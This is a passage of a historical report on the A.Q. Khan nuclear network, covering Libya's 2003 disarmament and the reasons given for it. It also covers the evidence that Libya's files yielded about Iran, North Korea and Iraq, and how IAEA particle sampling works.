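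The US government reached a different conclusion about two of the managers. In January 2009, after a review lasting several years, it imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies, according to the State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009). The people included Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain, Scomi's chief executive, and Shamsul Bahrin bin Rukiban, whom doc.surf's *scomi precision engineering nuclear scandal*, an online encyclopaedia article, identifies as SCOPE's general manager. Neither Scomi nor SCOPE was among the three companies.

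The State Department's formal notice, *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), stated that both men had "materially and with requisite knowledge contributed" to a country's efforts to obtain nuclear weapons or uninspected weapons material. That contradicts the Malaysian finding, but the notice gave no evidence. The sanctions barred the two men from US government contracts and from support by the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports. They also barred US imports from the men for two years. The government froze the property of ten others, including Khan, Tahir and Griffin, but not that of these two men.

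Malaysia's foreign minister, Rais Yatim, said his country would not accept the allegations without proof, according to The Nut Graph (2009), a Malaysian news site. Scomi maintained that Tahir had duped it. In April 2009 the company put a three-person committee in charge while it sought a ruling that the sanctions did not affect its business with American companies, according to Business Recorder's *Malaysia Scomi names managers; chief executive in US probe* (2009). The State Department's *Lifting of Sanctions on Person* (2011) announced in July 2011 that the US government had lifted the sanctions on Shah Hakim, but lifting them did not withdraw the finding that he had known what he was contributing to.

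## Why Libya gave up its programme

When the BBC China reached Taranto in October 2003, Libyan, British and American officials had been talking in secret about Libya's weapons for about six months. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Participants and scholars have attributed the decision to the invasion of Iraq, sanctions, patient bargaining, the nuclear programme's own failure and the seizure of the ship's cargo.

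### Lockerbie and the first offers

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in a coup in 1969 and began seeking a nuclear bomb the following year. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on how the United States and Britain pressed Libya to disarm, he first wanted prestige in the Arab world and a counterweight to Israel's nuclear weapons. In April 1986, American aircraft bombed Libya after a Libyan-backed attack on a West Berlin nightclub, and from then on he wanted a bomb mainly to deter the United States.

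In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people, 189 of them Americans. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence officers, and in 1992 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions to make Libya surrender them. Libyan officials later said they had offered to give up the nuclear programme before those sanctions began. The United States turned down Libya's approaches, partly because of pressure from the victims' families, and in 1995 Libya went back to Khan.

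The deadlock ended in August 1998, when the two governments proposed to try the suspects before a Scottish court in the Netherlands. Libya handed them over in April 1999, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. The United States kept its own sanctions, and American officials told Libya that it would not lift them until Libya dealt with its weapons.

Secret talks between the three countries began the next month. Martin Indyk, the assistant secretary of state who led the American side, wrote in *The Iraq War did not Force Gadaffi's Hand* (2004) that Libya offered at the outset to surrender its weapons programmes. The specific offers he describes concerned chemical weapons. Libya would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and open its facilities to inspection. The Americans put the subject off because they wanted to settle Lockerbie first and thought Libya's nuclear programme "barely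 existed", but Libya had received its first 20 centrifuges two years earlier.

The Bush administration took up the talks in 2001. In *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb*, Leverett (2004) recalls that when he worked on the State Department's policy planning staff, American and British officials gave the Libyans a "script" of what to do and say about Lockerbie to have the UN sanctions lifted permanently. Libya accepted civil liability for the bombing in March 2003 and agreed that August to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion.

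Britain had meanwhile raised the weapons issue directly with Gaddafi. Foreign Office minister Mike O'Brien discussed it with him in August 2002, and Prime Minister Tony Blair followed up with a letter that autumn.

### Nine months of secret talks

*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) gives the most detailed chronology of 2003. Tobey served on President Bush's National Security Council staff and interviewed nine former officials. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Musa Kusa, Libya's head of foreign intelligence, approached the British and said they wanted to "clear the air". A senior British intelligence officer took the message to Washington on 20 March, the day the Iraq war began. Bush and Blair agreed to test Libya's sincerity through their intelligence services, and the CIA gave the job to Stephen Kappes, a senior officer in its clandestine service.

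The table combines Tobey's dates with those in *They Will Laugh at Us*.

| Date in 2003 | Contact | What Libya offered or admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Kusa met Kappes and his MI6 counterpart in Geneva | Libya had broken almost every arms-control treaty it had signed; it might end its programmes, but Kusa said nothing about verification |
| Late May, August | Two meetings in Europe, with Saif present | No progress on verification; in August, an invitation to see Gaddafi |
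| Early September | Gaddafi received the two officers in Tripoli | He wanted to "clean the file" and rejected inspections, but might allow "visits" by experts |
| 7 October | A British officer told Libya about the seizure | People who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment; experts could come |
| 19–29 October | First visit by American and British experts | Incomplete answers, above all on nuclear work |
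| 20 November | Kappes and his counterpart presented more evidence in England, including a recording of Khan | No new admission reported |
| 1–12 December | Second visit by experts | A nuclear weapons programme, purchases of UF6, bomb designs from Khan, 25 tons of mustard agent |
| 16 December | Six hours of talks in London | Libya would name each kind of weapon and let all related materials be removed |
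| 18 December | Blair telephoned Gaddafi | Two draft statements, neither explicit enough for Britain and the United States |

The Libyans who met the first team of experts did not seem to know who the visitors were or who had authorised the visit, and some apparently suspected that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. To get small concessions, the visitors packed their bags and threatened to leave. By the end of the second visit they had seen more than ten nuclear-related sites, according to the CIA's *Unclassified Report to Congress on the Acquisition of Technology*. The foreign minister read out the final statement on 19 December, and Gaddafi endorsed it in writing.

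### Removing the equipment

In January 2004 an American C-17 transport aircraft flew out the UF6, the most important centrifuge parts and the guidance sets for Libya's Scud-C missiles. The bulkier items, including the remaining centrifuge parts, the uranium conversion plant and the missiles, left by ship in March. IAEA inspectors watched the removal of enrichment equipment between 28 February and 9 March. Libya also agreed with Russia and the IAEA to send unused HEU reactor fuel to Russia. The yellowcake stayed in Libya.

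The March cargo also contained flow-forming machines and 38 tons of maraging steel, so Libya had the metal for L-2 rotors and machines that could shape it. Making balanced rotors would still have required skills that Libya's engineers had not shown.

Donald Mahley, who led the verification and removal work, said that the Libyans usually took his team wherever it asked to go, quickly and without argument. But they held back several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, which the American and British teams missed. After Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011, the interim government announced that it had found them.

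The United States began to keep its side of the bargain in 2004. It ended its ban on travel to Libya in February, started easing sanctions in April and lifted most of the remaining ones in September.

### Fear after the invasion of Iraq

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, presented Libya's decision as a result of the Iraq war. In a 2004 election debate, Bush said Libya understood that America would enforce its doctrine of acting against threats. Cheney pointed out that Libya made its announcement only days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Kappes thought the Libyans were also deeply impressed by how quickly a small American force unseated the Taliban in Afghanistan. Robert Joseph, the White House official who led the American side in London, sensed that Saddam's capture weighed heavily on the Libyan delegation.

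Saddam Hussein's capture on 13 December came too late to explain Libya's disclosures, because the second visit had ended the day before. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that the capture made Gaddafi balk, and that he relented only after Blair's call. Joseph's impression is compatible with this, since fear may make a ruler more reluctant to confess.

The invasion of Iraq is harder to rule out as a cause. Leverett argues that it was not the driving force, since Libya made its approach before the war began. But Libya did so only shortly before, when Gaddafi could see the war coming. That March, he told the French newspaper Le Figaro that the world would soon learn whether Iran, Saudi Arabia or Libya would be next.

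Libya's earlier behaviour is better evidence against fear as the main cause. It had offered to give up or discuss its weapons in the 1990s, when nobody was about to invade. Direct threats had tended to backfire. Libya became more committed to the bomb after the 1986 air strikes, and it kept buying after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the chapter, Libya paid Khan for the full centrifuge plant in late 2001 or early 2002. It is unclear from the IAEA's dates whether Libya ordered the plant before the 2001 attacks, but the bomb drawings and most of the L-2 parts arrived after them.

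Most of the witnesses had a stake in how Libya's decision was explained. The Bush administration had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and needed another justification for the war. Indyk and Leverett had worked on the diplomacy they credited for the decision. Libyan officials disliked the suggestion that they had acted out of fear. The political scientists Jentleson and Whytock (2005) conclude in *Who "Won" Libya?* that the threat of force was a factor but probably not the most important one. One American official told them that it may have "accelerated" Libya's decision.

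### Sanctions and the oil industry

Libya's oil industry was built on American technology, which American sanctions prevented it from replacing. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had been reconditioning parts from junkyards. In 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s. Jentleson and Whytock describe a dispute in the regime during the 1990s between officials who wanted foreign investment and others who wanted to keep defying the West. Gaddafi sided with the first group in 1998, and the following spring Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects for trial in the Netherlands.

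This explanation fits the order of the negotiations well. With the Lockerbie case nearly settled in early 2003, the weapons were the main remaining obstacle to ending American sanctions, and Libya raised the issue itself. Its delegation in London still tried to discuss lifting the sanctions first.

However, a shortage of money cannot have forced the decision in 2003. Oil prices had recovered, and Libya's annual oil revenue had risen from under $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion in 2000–2003. Libya needed equipment and investors more than cash. The wish for trade also does not explain why Libya ordered thousands of centrifuges while it was seeking better relations. *They Will Laugh at Us* suggests that Gaddafi was pursuing both courses so that he would have the bomb if diplomacy failed.

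### Assurances that the regime would survive

Jentleson and Whytock regard Libya as a success for coercive diplomacy, which combines threats and limited pressure with rewards. They think it works best when the demands don't include removing the government, each concession brings a reward, and the target believes that refusing will leave it worse off. President Reagan's pressure in the 1980s failed partly because it seemed aimed at Gaddafi himself. The later talks succeeded because American and British officials repeatedly assured Libya that they wanted only a change of policy.

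*They Will Laugh at Us* gives these assurances even more weight. Its argument is that a government which expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply, however frightening the threat. Saif said that his father "suspected an ambush". The record contains many attempts to calm this fear:

- In 1999 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, wrote to Gaddafi that the Lockerbie trial would not be used to undermine the regime.
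- In 2001 William Burns, who had taken over the talks for the State Department, told the Libyans that the United States had no interest in regime change.
- In 2003 a senior British official delivered a letter from Blair, after the Libyans asked to meet someone other than an undercover intelligence officer.
- The White House kept the talks from John Bolton, the State Department official who had wanted Bush to include Libya in his "axis of evil".

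But Kappes told the Libyans that they would get nothing until the United States had verified their disarmament. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, reports in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that Libya sought a security guarantee but did not receive one. It is also unclear exactly what the negotiators promised and how each side understood it.

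The chapter rates the assurances as weak in March 2003 and strong by December. This is hard to test, because by December the British and Americans had also shown Libya how much they knew. The chapter treats that disclosure as part of the reassurance. After the invasion of Iraq, Gaddafi told his foreign minister he feared that a confession would give Libya's enemies evidence. Libya risked less by admitting what the British and Americans already knew and had kept secret. Saif later supported this reading, saying the discreet handling of the seizure had convinced his father that the Americans did not want to humiliate him.

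### A programme that was failing

Braut-Hegghammer describes Libya's programme as a series of initiatives that collapsed, mainly because the state was too weak to run them. On this view, Gaddafi gave up little of value. Inspectors' findings support her judgement of the programme, since Libya lacked both rotors and a supply of UF6.

Libya's leaders may not have seen it that way. Some officials told her there had not been much of a programme and that Libya had done well out of the deal. But Saif and Matuq Matuq, who ran the programme in its last years, both said that Libya had been about five years from producing a weapon. She considers the estimate unrealistic but thinks senior officials may have believed it. They also had a reason to exaggerate, because by then they felt that the West had given Libya too little in return.

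Libya's spending suggests that Gaddafi still had hopes for the programme, since he was paying for an enrichment plant long after his engineers had failed to build their own centrifuge. Slow progress made the programme easier to trade away, but progress had been slow since the 1980s, so it cannot explain why Libya settled in 2003.

### What the seizure changed

American officials told HeraldNet that before the seizure Libya had set no date for experts to visit its weapons sites, and that afterwards the experts were in the country within two weeks. This matches Tobey's dates, which have Libya learning of the seizure on 7 October and the team arriving twelve days later. Gaddafi had already accepted the idea of visits in September, so the seizure probably pushed Libya to set a firm date.

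The seizure also made Libya more candid about enrichment, since it could hardly deny having a centrifuge programme when its opponents held the casings. But the experts left in October without a full account, and Libya made its major admissions in December, after learning of the Khan recording at a November meeting. The cargo was one part of the intelligence that Libya's opponents revealed to it.

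The seizure cannot explain why Libya started talking, because Saif and Kusa approached the British more than six months before it. In April, Kusa was already suggesting that Libya would end its programmes. Condoleezza Rice's later claim, quoted by Boese, that the seizure was "probably helping" Gaddafi's decision is reasonable if it refers to the final stage.

Without the seizure, Libya might have tried to trade away its chemical weapons and missiles while keeping quiet about the centrifuges. Its offers in 1999 focused on chemical weapons, and even in October 2003 it disclosed least about its nuclear work. Its explanation for the shipment may be true, because Libya had placed the order before the talks began and few Libyans knew about the talks. But nobody had cancelled the order, and the parts kept coming while Kusa was promising to disarm.

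The British and Americans could have exposed the enrichment programme without seizing the cargo. On 25 September, before the seizure, CIA director George Tenet showed President Musharraf blueprints and drawings that the agency had taken from Khan's network. The CIA could have shown the Libyans similar papers, but papers would have been easier to dismiss as forgeries. The cargo probably saved months of argument over whether an enrichment programme existed.

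### After Gaddafi's fall

A year after the announcement, *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) called the case a model for ending a weapons programme by changing a regime's behaviour without replacing the regime. In 2011 an uprising backed by NATO air power overthrew Gaddafi.

Other governments under pressure soon cited his fate. According to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*, Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, said Iran would not follow Libya's path. North Korea's state news agency argued in 2016 that Saddam and Gaddafi "could not escape the fate of destruction" after giving up their nuclear programmes. In 2018 Bolton, by then the national security adviser, recommended Libya as a model for North Korea. Pyongyang and American analysts criticised the remark, according to a note published with *Intelligence and Policy Community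 Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2018).

These statements are weak evidence that Libya's fate changed anyone's policy. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in early 2003 and claimed to have finished extracting plutonium from 8,000 spent fuel rods by that June, six months before Libya's announcement. Gaddafi's fall gave it a better argument for a course it had already chosen. Braut-Hegghammer adds that other states were unlikely to copy Libya even before 2011. The Libyan officials she met in 2005 and 2006 already felt cheated, because the deal had brought limited economic benefits and they thought other countries treated them as second-class members of international bodies.

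Whether disarming led to Gaddafi's fall depends on what weapons he would otherwise have had by 2011. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, thinks governments would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya. But Libya was unlikely to have built a nuclear weapon by then, because it depended on a supply network that the CIA and MI6 had already infiltrated. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that because Libya had disarmed, nobody could use or steal a nuclear weapon in the chaos of 2011. This benefited Libya's neighbours and the rest of the world, but it gives a ruler in Gaddafi's position little reason to disarm.

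The events of 2011 probably matter most for how they change the promises such a ruler will demand. Saif told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's hardest questions had been whether disarmament would make it easier for Western powers to support a popular uprising. The assurances of 2003 dealt mainly with what the American and British governments intended at the time. They could not bind later governments or determine how those governments would respond to a revolt inside Libya.

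## What Libya's evidence revealed about the network's other customers

By the time Libya renounced its programme in December 2003, IAEA inspectors had already seen centrifuges of Khan's type in Iran, and Western intelligence agencies had suspected for years that he was also supplying North Korea. Libya was the first customer to open its files, so investigators could compare its machines, drawings, payments and weapon documents with what they knew about the other customers.

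### What Libya handed over

Libya handed over its documents in stages. In January 2004 inspectors received one drawing of the L-2 centrifuge, a schematic of the L-1 and some other documents. Libya later handed over another L-1 drawing, a hard drive and the two compact discs with full sets of drawings and manuals. According to the IAEA's May 2004 report, the hard drive held a promotional film about a nuclear laboratory in the country that had supplied the L-1s. Albright and Hinderstein write that the bomb drawings reportedly reached the inspectors in two white plastic shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop.

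| Evidence | What the IAEA did with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge drawings | Compared several versions with each other and with parts seen in Iran | Features in common with the P-1 and P-2 |
| Centrifuges and parts, by then in the United States | Took an inventory and asked suppliers' governments for help | Foreign sources for motors, magnets and frequency converters |
| Details of payments | Checked them against shipping papers and interviews | Support for Libya's account of the L-2 order |
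| Weapon papers | Examined the paper and the printing; questioned Pakistan and network members | Likely origin and route of most of the information |
| Contacts in the network | Interviewed them | Dealings before 1995 that Libya had left out |
| UF6 cylinders | Analysed the uranium and its impurities | The route, but at first no source |

Libya's L-1 and L-2 centrifuges both derive from European designs, so a resemblance to Iran's machines could mean only that both countries had copies of the same originals. Shared changes that Pakistan's engineers made later are better evidence of a common seller. Albright and Hinderstein report that the inspectors who first saw Iran's centrifuges recognised a Dutch design with distinctive modifications. In August 2004 the IAEA wrote only that the Libyan drawings had "a number of common features" with the P-1 and P-2 designs and with P-1 parts in Iran.

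Payment records provided a check on quantities. A mismatch with shipping records could mean that Libya was hiding equipment it had paid for or the deal behind a shipment. The agency found Libya's account of the L-2 order consistent with both sets of records.

Outsiders supplied information that Libya had left out. In 2007 members of the network revealed its contacts with Libya before 1995, and the IAEA's 2008 report describes a similar discovery about plutonium, the other material for a bomb. Former employees of the firm that had arranged Libya's uranium conversion plant mentioned designs for other facilities, and in December 2006 Libya showed inspectors a set of microfiches. These included designs for a plant that could separate about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel. The agency used the documents to identify some of the engineering companies and interviewed their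 engineers, who had done the work in 1986. The engineers knew that the work was secret and that the plants were for a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. Crail reports that an official close to the IAEA said the companies were German.

Other leads failed. In 2005 Libya named the company that had sold it uranium compounds for laboratory use, most of them in bottles labelled as non-nuclear chemicals. The country where the company claimed to be based replied that the labels were false.

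The evidence about the network's other customers varies a great deal in strength:

| Country | Centrifuge technology | Weapon information |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Sale established, and largely admitted | A paper on casting uranium metal; no proof of a bomb design |
| North Korea | Sale very likely; quantity uncertain | Suspicion only |
| Iraq | Well-documented offer in 1990; no known delivery | Part of the same offer; no known delivery |
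| Egypt and Syria | Reported offers, reportedly refused | Nothing specific |
| Unnamed customer | Intercepted talk of a new deal | Unknown |

### Iran

Iran's programme came to light before Libya's. An Iranian opposition group began revealing secret sites in August 2002, and inspectors visited the enrichment plant at Natanz the following February. Corera writes in *The nuclear shopping-mall* that when the inspector Olli Heinonen asked his Iranian escort how the country had progressed so quickly, the escort said the information had come from the internet. A British inspector later recognised the machines from his work at Urenco in the early 1970s.

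In January 2005 Iran showed the IAEA a handwritten page listing what a foreign intermediary had offered it in 1987. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the list included a dismantled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 centrifuges and the means to turn UF6 into metal and cast it. Casting uranium metal is a step in making a bomb core but is not needed for ordinary reactor fuel. Iran said it had received only some parts of one or two centrifuges, with drawings and specifications, and had bought some of the other equipment directly from other suppliers.

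Iran later produced a confidential letter about the purchase, written by the head of its atomic energy organisation and endorsed by the prime minister in March 1987. The agency concluded that Iran's account of the declared P-1 technology from that year was consistent with the agency's other information, but it had not identified who wrote the handwritten page. Accounts of the price are less reliable. Corera writes that Iran paid about $3 million for designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, whereas Tahir gave that figure for the two containers of used centrifuges in the mid-1990s. Someone may have attached the sum to the wrong deal.

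Libya's evidence was most useful for understanding the network's deliveries to Iran in the 1990s. Iran said the network had approached an Iranian company with a new offer in 1993. After interviewing Libyan officials and network members, the IAEA concluded in November 2007 that Libya had originally ordered most of the items Iran received between 1994 and 1996. Much of Libya's order had been stuck in Dubai since the UN embargo, which gave the network a good reason to look for another buyer. That makes Iran's account plausible, although the agency could not confirm which side had approached the other first. Albright and Hinderstein describe the same deliveries as Pakistan's surplus P-1 centrifuges. Both descriptions could be right if Khan had planned to fill Libya's order from Pakistan's old stock.

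Iran complained that many of the parts were of poor quality. Key members of the network confirmed that, to compensate, it gave Iran a full set of general P-2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. This is hard to reconcile with Iran's 2005 statement that it never discussed the P-2 design with the network between 1996 and 1999. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the IAEA had complained that year of "changing or contradictory information" about Iran's P-2 work.

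Iran said it did no work on the P-2 until 2002, when a private company took a contract to develop a modified version. The owner bought 150 suitable magnets and tried to buy tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled the orders. That was far more than he needed to test a few machines, so he was probably hoping to equip a plant.

Iran's account, the accounts of network members and shipping documents agree closely enough to establish beyond reasonable doubt that the network sold Iran P-1 technology. The evidence that it also supplied P-2 drawings is almost as strong. According to Corera, some network members claimed that Iran had also received P-2 centrifuges. Iran denied it, and the agency found no credible purchasing records to support the claim.

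### Khan's confession and North Korea

Investigators had much less evidence from North Korea, which expelled IAEA inspectors at the end of 2002. Khan's confession of February 2004 was the clearest public statement that North Korea had bought from the network.

Khan confessed after American pressure. Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, recalled phoning Musharraf early that year to warn him that Washington was about to go public with what it knew. Pakistan soon detained Khan, and after he confessed, it gave him a conditional pardon and put him under house arrest. It detained many others but, as of 2006, had prosecuted none. The IAEA could only send Khan written questions, and the CIA had to pass its questions through Pakistan's Inter Services Intelligence agency, so neither could press him on an evasive answer or check his account against documents with him present.

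Musharraf wrote in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges and had coached its specialists. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession, telling journalists he had made it under pressure. That July he told the Associated Press that Pakistan's army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. Musharraf had an interest in blaming Khan, and Khan in blaming the army, but both said that centrifuges had gone to North Korea, so the delivery is easier to believe than either man's account of who approved it.

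Two dozen machines would have been useful mainly as models to copy. Even if all were P-2s, each producing 5 SWU a year, they could have made only about 0.6 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium annually.

North Korea revealed an enrichment programme in November 2010, according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011). The country showed a plant at its Yongbyon nuclear site to the American scientist Siegfried Hecker, and the IAEA then interviewed him. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report*, write that the layout and centrifuges he described appeared consistent with what Khan had supplied to other countries. Khan had given his network a design for a cascade of 344 P-2 centrifuges, close to the number in a North Korean cascade.

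The North Korean plant held about 2,000 centrifuges. The Foreign Policy Association's *Proof in the Pudding* reports the Associated Press's inference that North Korea had either bought them before the network collapsed and stored them, or found new suppliers. North Korea could also have built them itself from Khan's drawings and sample machines. The evidence makes a sale of centrifuge technology very likely, but it does not show how much equipment North Korea bought.

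### Where Libya's UF6 came from

Libya's UF6 was physical evidence of a link to North Korea. In May 2004 the New York Times reported that the large cylinder had apparently come from North Korea in early 2001, according to Dawn's *North Korea ships uranium to Libya*. But the Malaysian police, citing American and British intelligence officials, had earlier written that UF6 went to Libya from Pakistan in 2001, as the Arms Control Association noted.

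In February 2005 American newspapers reported that government scientists had concluded that Libya's uranium hexafluoride (UF6) came from North Korea. Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea Sold UF6 to Libya* (2005) quotes the New York Times as saying that tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had ruled out Pakistan and other suspects. One official put the certainty of a North Korean source at "90 percent or better". The Washington Times (2005) reported that canisters from Libya carried traces of radioactive material from North Korea's Yongbyon site, and the Washington Post cited a test for plutonium.

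These tests could not prove as much as the officials claimed. Ruling out known sources does not rule out a source that nobody has sampled. Plutonium on the outside of a cylinder would show that the cylinder had been in North Korea, but not who had made its contents. The IAEA tested samples taken from the same container at the same time and found no plutonium. The Americans had not shared their plutonium results with the agency, according to Arms Control Wonk (2005), and officials said the container had come from Pakistan.

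American officials nevertheless presented the case to China and South Korea as proof, as Wolfsthal (2005), in *Not So Fast*, described. A month later the Washington Post reporter Dafna Linzer wrote that two White House officials, Michael Green and William Tobey, had misled allies about it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Did the Bush Administration Lie to Allies about North Korea?* (2005). (Tobey later wrote the detailed chronology of Libya's disarmament talks.)

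The IAEA spent several more years on the question. Natural uranium contains almost the same proportion of U-235 wherever it comes from, so the agency looked at the impurities that ore and chemical processing leave in UF6. In 2008 it reported that it had compared these impurities with historical databases and found no match. A database can identify only material that somebody has already sampled, so the UF6 could still have come from North Korea or any other unsampled plant. North Korea had never declared a plant that made UF6, and in the 1990s it had refused to let inspectors take samples at plants it had agreed to freeze, according to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011).

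In September 2011 the agency stated, in a passage quoted by the Foreign Policy Association, that all three cylinders had been in North Korea before they went to Libya. It still could not confirm where the uranium came from, but thought it "very likely" that the natural UF6 in the large cylinder was North Korean and that the contents of the two small ones were not. If so, North Korea had a secret plant for making UF6 before 2001.

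The small cylinders fit this conclusion. One held depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, so it probably came from a country with a working enrichment plant. Both had arrived in Libya with the two L-2 centrifuges from Pakistan. Cylinders seem to have been moving between North Korea and Khan's suppliers, and the large one could have been filled in North Korea and still reached Libya through Pakistan. The 2005 American claim was probably right about the large cylinder, but the evidence made public at the time did not justify the officials' confidence.

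### Iraq and other possible customers

The IAEA had learned of Khan's offer to Iraq in 1995, eight years before Libya opened its files. Inspectors found papers about it at the farm of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had defected. Albright and Hinderstein describe a one-page memo dated 6 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A man who said he represented Khan had offered Iraqi intelligence a bomb design and help enriching uranium and building the weapon. He said Khan would obtain materials from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai.

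Iraqi intelligence officers thought the motive was money. Officials in the weapons programme suspected a trap but advised asking for a sample, and the programme's former leaders later told inspectors that none had arrived. The deal had little time to go further before war began in January 1991. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer, and the IAEA had not resolved the matter when its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998.

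The memo proves that a man made an offer in Khan's name. Libya's evidence made it much more credible that he spoke for Khan, because the network later sold Libya the same combination of enrichment technology and a bomb design, largely through Dubai.

The evidence for Egypt and Syria is thinner. Albright and Hinderstein mention reports that both countries refused offers, which investigators were still trying to verify in 2006. They also note that Khan travelled to Afghanistan between 1997 and 2003. This raised fears that he or his associates had helped al-Qaeda, but the travel alone does not show that he sold anything there. The CIA named a different Pakistani engineer, Bashir al-Din Mahmood, as someone who might have helped al-Qaeda and had reportedly met Osama bin Laden.

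According to Corera, intelligence agencies listening to Khan's circle late in the network's life overheard businessmen discussing a new deal. He does not name the buyer. The conversation could have concerned a new country, an existing customer or a proposal that came to nothing. Libya's records cover only what the network sold to Libya, so investigators cannot use them to rule out another customer.

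### Weapon designs on computers

The bomb drawings found in Libya had come to Pakistan from China. HeraldNet's *China ID'd as source of Libyan nuke papers* reports that American, British and IAEA experts analysed them after they were taken to Washington. Albright and Hinderstein match the design to a warhead that China tested on a missile in 1966, and think the papers confirm that China gave Pakistan substantial help with nuclear weapons in the early 1980s.

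Libya insisted that it had received this information only on paper. The IAEA said in May 2004 that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove such statements.

The agency later learned that members of the network had more weapon information than Libya had handed over, some of it on computers. Its 2008 report lists documents on converting highly enriched uranium, casting and machining it, and testing weapon components. These were more up to date than a related document in Iran, probably the 15-page paper on turning UF6 into metal and casting it into hemispheres. Iran said the network had supplied this paper in 1987 without being asked. The difference in age suggests the network kept collecting weapon information after 1987, so a later customer could have received something better than Iran's paper.

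Investigators could account for centrifuges because each one has to be made, shipped and stored. Libya's machines went to the United States, where the IAEA could compare them with orders, payments and shipping papers. Digital designs were harder to trace because a file can be copied without removing the original, and the copy can be sent without a crate, a customs form or a separate payment. The Swiss government destroyed the files it had seized from the Tinners in 2007, but this did not remove copies held elsewhere. To be sure that none remained, investigators would have had to find every computer and disc on which anyone in the network had stored the designs, and everyone they had sent them to.

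A country needs more than the files to build the weapon. Libya had never enriched any uranium itself, and its set lacked a few drawings, so it would have had to go back to the supplier or develop and test those parts on its own. Other customers were better placed to use the design. The warhead was too wide for Libya's Scuds, but Albright and Hinderstein thought North Korea's Nodong missile and Iran's Shahab-3 could carry it.

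## Tracing enriched-uranium particles in Iran to Pakistani centrifuge parts

In 2003 IAEA inspectors found microscopic particles of highly enriched uranium at two sites in Iran, although Iran had told them it had never enriched any uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. The agency spent more than two years testing that claim and needed parts from Pakistan to do so.

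### How inspectors read a particle

A little UF6 escapes whenever someone opens a pipe or takes a centrifuge apart. It reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles, which settle on floors, tools and machine parts. Cleaning rarely removes all of them. Environmental sampling finds and analyses them in four steps:

1. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, called swipes, and seal each one in a bag. They use clean gloves so that they do not bring in uranium from another site.
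2. A laboratory looks for the uranium particles among the ordinary dust. In one technique, technicians lay the dust against a plastic film and put both in a reactor, where neutrons split some of the U-235. The fragments scar the film and show where the uranium is. In another, an ion beam scans the dust and knocks atoms off it for analysis.
3. A mass spectrometer measures the isotopes in each particle. It gives the atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply, and then counts the atoms of each mass.
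4. Analysts compare the results with the uranium that the country has declared and with samples from places the particles might have come from.

A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs a few trillionths of a gram but contains billions of uranium atoms, enough to measure. Analysing particles one at a time reveals unusual ones that an average would hide. If a swipe picked up one particle of 70 percent U-235 and a thousand equally large particles of natural uranium, the mixture would contain 0.78 percent U-235, compared with 0.71 percent for natural uranium.

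The share of U-235 shows how far someone has enriched the uranium, and a depleted particle is usually waste from an enrichment plant.

U-236 helps show whether uranium had been in a reactor before enrichment. Natural uranium contains almost none. It forms in a reactor when a U-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron without splitting, which happens in about one in seven absorptions. A particle with a noticeable amount of U-236 therefore contains uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. Enrichment also concentrates U-236, but less strongly than U-235. Two particles with the same share of U-235 but different shares of U-236 probably came from different plants, or from one plant that used different feed. Matching shares are weaker evidence of a common source, since two plants may have used similar recycled uranium.

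The method had already exposed a false Iranian denial on a smaller matter. In July 2003, analysis of waste from a Tehran laboratory showed depleted uranium tetrafluoride, and in August Iran admitted to conversion experiments it had previously denied. The IAEA also found depleted uranium at Tehran's research reactor. Iran suggested it had come from shielded containers sent from abroad, and the agency accepted that this was possible after comparing the particles with samples from the countries concerned.

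But a swipe shows only that uranium reached a surface, not when or how. A negative result can also mean little if someone has cleared the site. Samples from Lavisan-Shian, a former defence ministry site in Tehran, contained no nuclear material, but Iran had razed the buildings, and the IAEA warned this would have made any material very difficult to detect.

### Natanz and the Kalaye Electric workshop

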